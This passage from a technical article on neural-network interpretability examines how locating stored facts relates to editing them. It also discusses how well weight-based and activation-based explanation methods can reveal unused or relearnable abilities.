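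A weight can also go unused because its result has no effect on the output of later layers. If unlearning leaves the network a·b·x with a = 0 and b = 6, the hidden value b·x is 6x, but the output is always zero. Whether b counts as used then depends on which output is measured. Bushnaq and colleagues judge a piece by its effect on the final output, so they would count b as never needed, while Cao and colleagues judge it by the output of its own matrix, so they would count b as in use.

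### Finding a fact and changing it

An explanation that correctly identifies where a network stores something may not show the best place to change it. Causal Tracing, a method for locating facts in language models, damages the model's representation of the subject of a question, then restores the original activations one layer at a time. The layer where this best brings back the right answer is taken to be where the model stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared these layers with the layers where editing worked best and found essentially no relation. Edits to the MLP weights of layers 4 to 9 succeeded even when tracing located the fact in other layers. The result held for other ways of locating facts, other editing methods and other models.

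The network a·b·x suggests why. When a = 6 and b = 1, the number 6 is stored in a, but doubling either a or b changes the output from 6x to 12x. Locating a fact identifies the part that currently supplies it, while an edit can use any part that can override the output.

Some later results show a closer link between where information is located and where editing works. In the image classifiers that Merullo and colleagues studied, the first and last layers separated memorised images from ordinary ones most clearly, and editing those layers also worked best. But in the language model, Merullo and colleagues had to find the best layers by trying edits on passages they knew to be memorised. They see their results as agreeing with Hase and colleagues that memorised material is hard to locate and probably widely spread.

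Bushnaq and colleagues edited a model by hand to make it complete emoticons with an "o". They found six pieces in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the output of one. The edit worked, with some side effects. A small correction trained on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. One trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers had deliberately chosen a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces.

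Cao and colleagues deleted the pieces with the largest estimated effect on a chosen feature of the activations. In Qwen, the resulting change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random pieces. Deleting pieces found with the older method was no better than chance. Deleting a piece tests whether the network was using it, and a good decomposition should find pieces the network uses. Successful deletion doesn't show where to write in a new fact, which is what Hase and colleagues asked.

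### What each kind of explanation can miss

An explanation drawn from a network's weights should state which inputs each part was tested on. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the network relies on a part or merely contains it. The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of method. For example, the flat parts of OLMo-2 7B would look almost dispensable in a test on ordinary text, but the model depends on them almost entirely for memorised quotations.

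The most common methods for explaining a network from its activations either fit a dictionary of patterns to the activations on a large sample of text or replace a layer with a wider one that is easier to read. Neither method can represent a direction that the sample never activates. Similarly, a probe can find a fact only in the activations it is given. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a replacement layer computes its results differently from the original network, which makes it hard to predict from the replacement how the original will behave on other kinds of input.

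Studying only a network's behaviour reveals the least about what its weights store. A researcher who saw only outputs on ordinary text could hardly have distinguished Lee and colleagues' converted model from one that had never learned Korean, and would not have predicted that it would relearn the language quickly.

The parts that a decomposition marks as never needed may be the best place to look for such hidden abilities, which is a reason not to discard them. In the network a·b·x with a = 0 and b = 6, the idle b makes relearning fast. The first training step changes only a, because the gradient for b is zero when a is zero. A recovered ability might therefore show up as a piece that goes from never needed to needed while its own weights stay almost the same. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest describing each training step as a set of changes to existing pieces, though they haven't yet tried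 it. To capture relearning, such a description would also have to track pieces that do not change.
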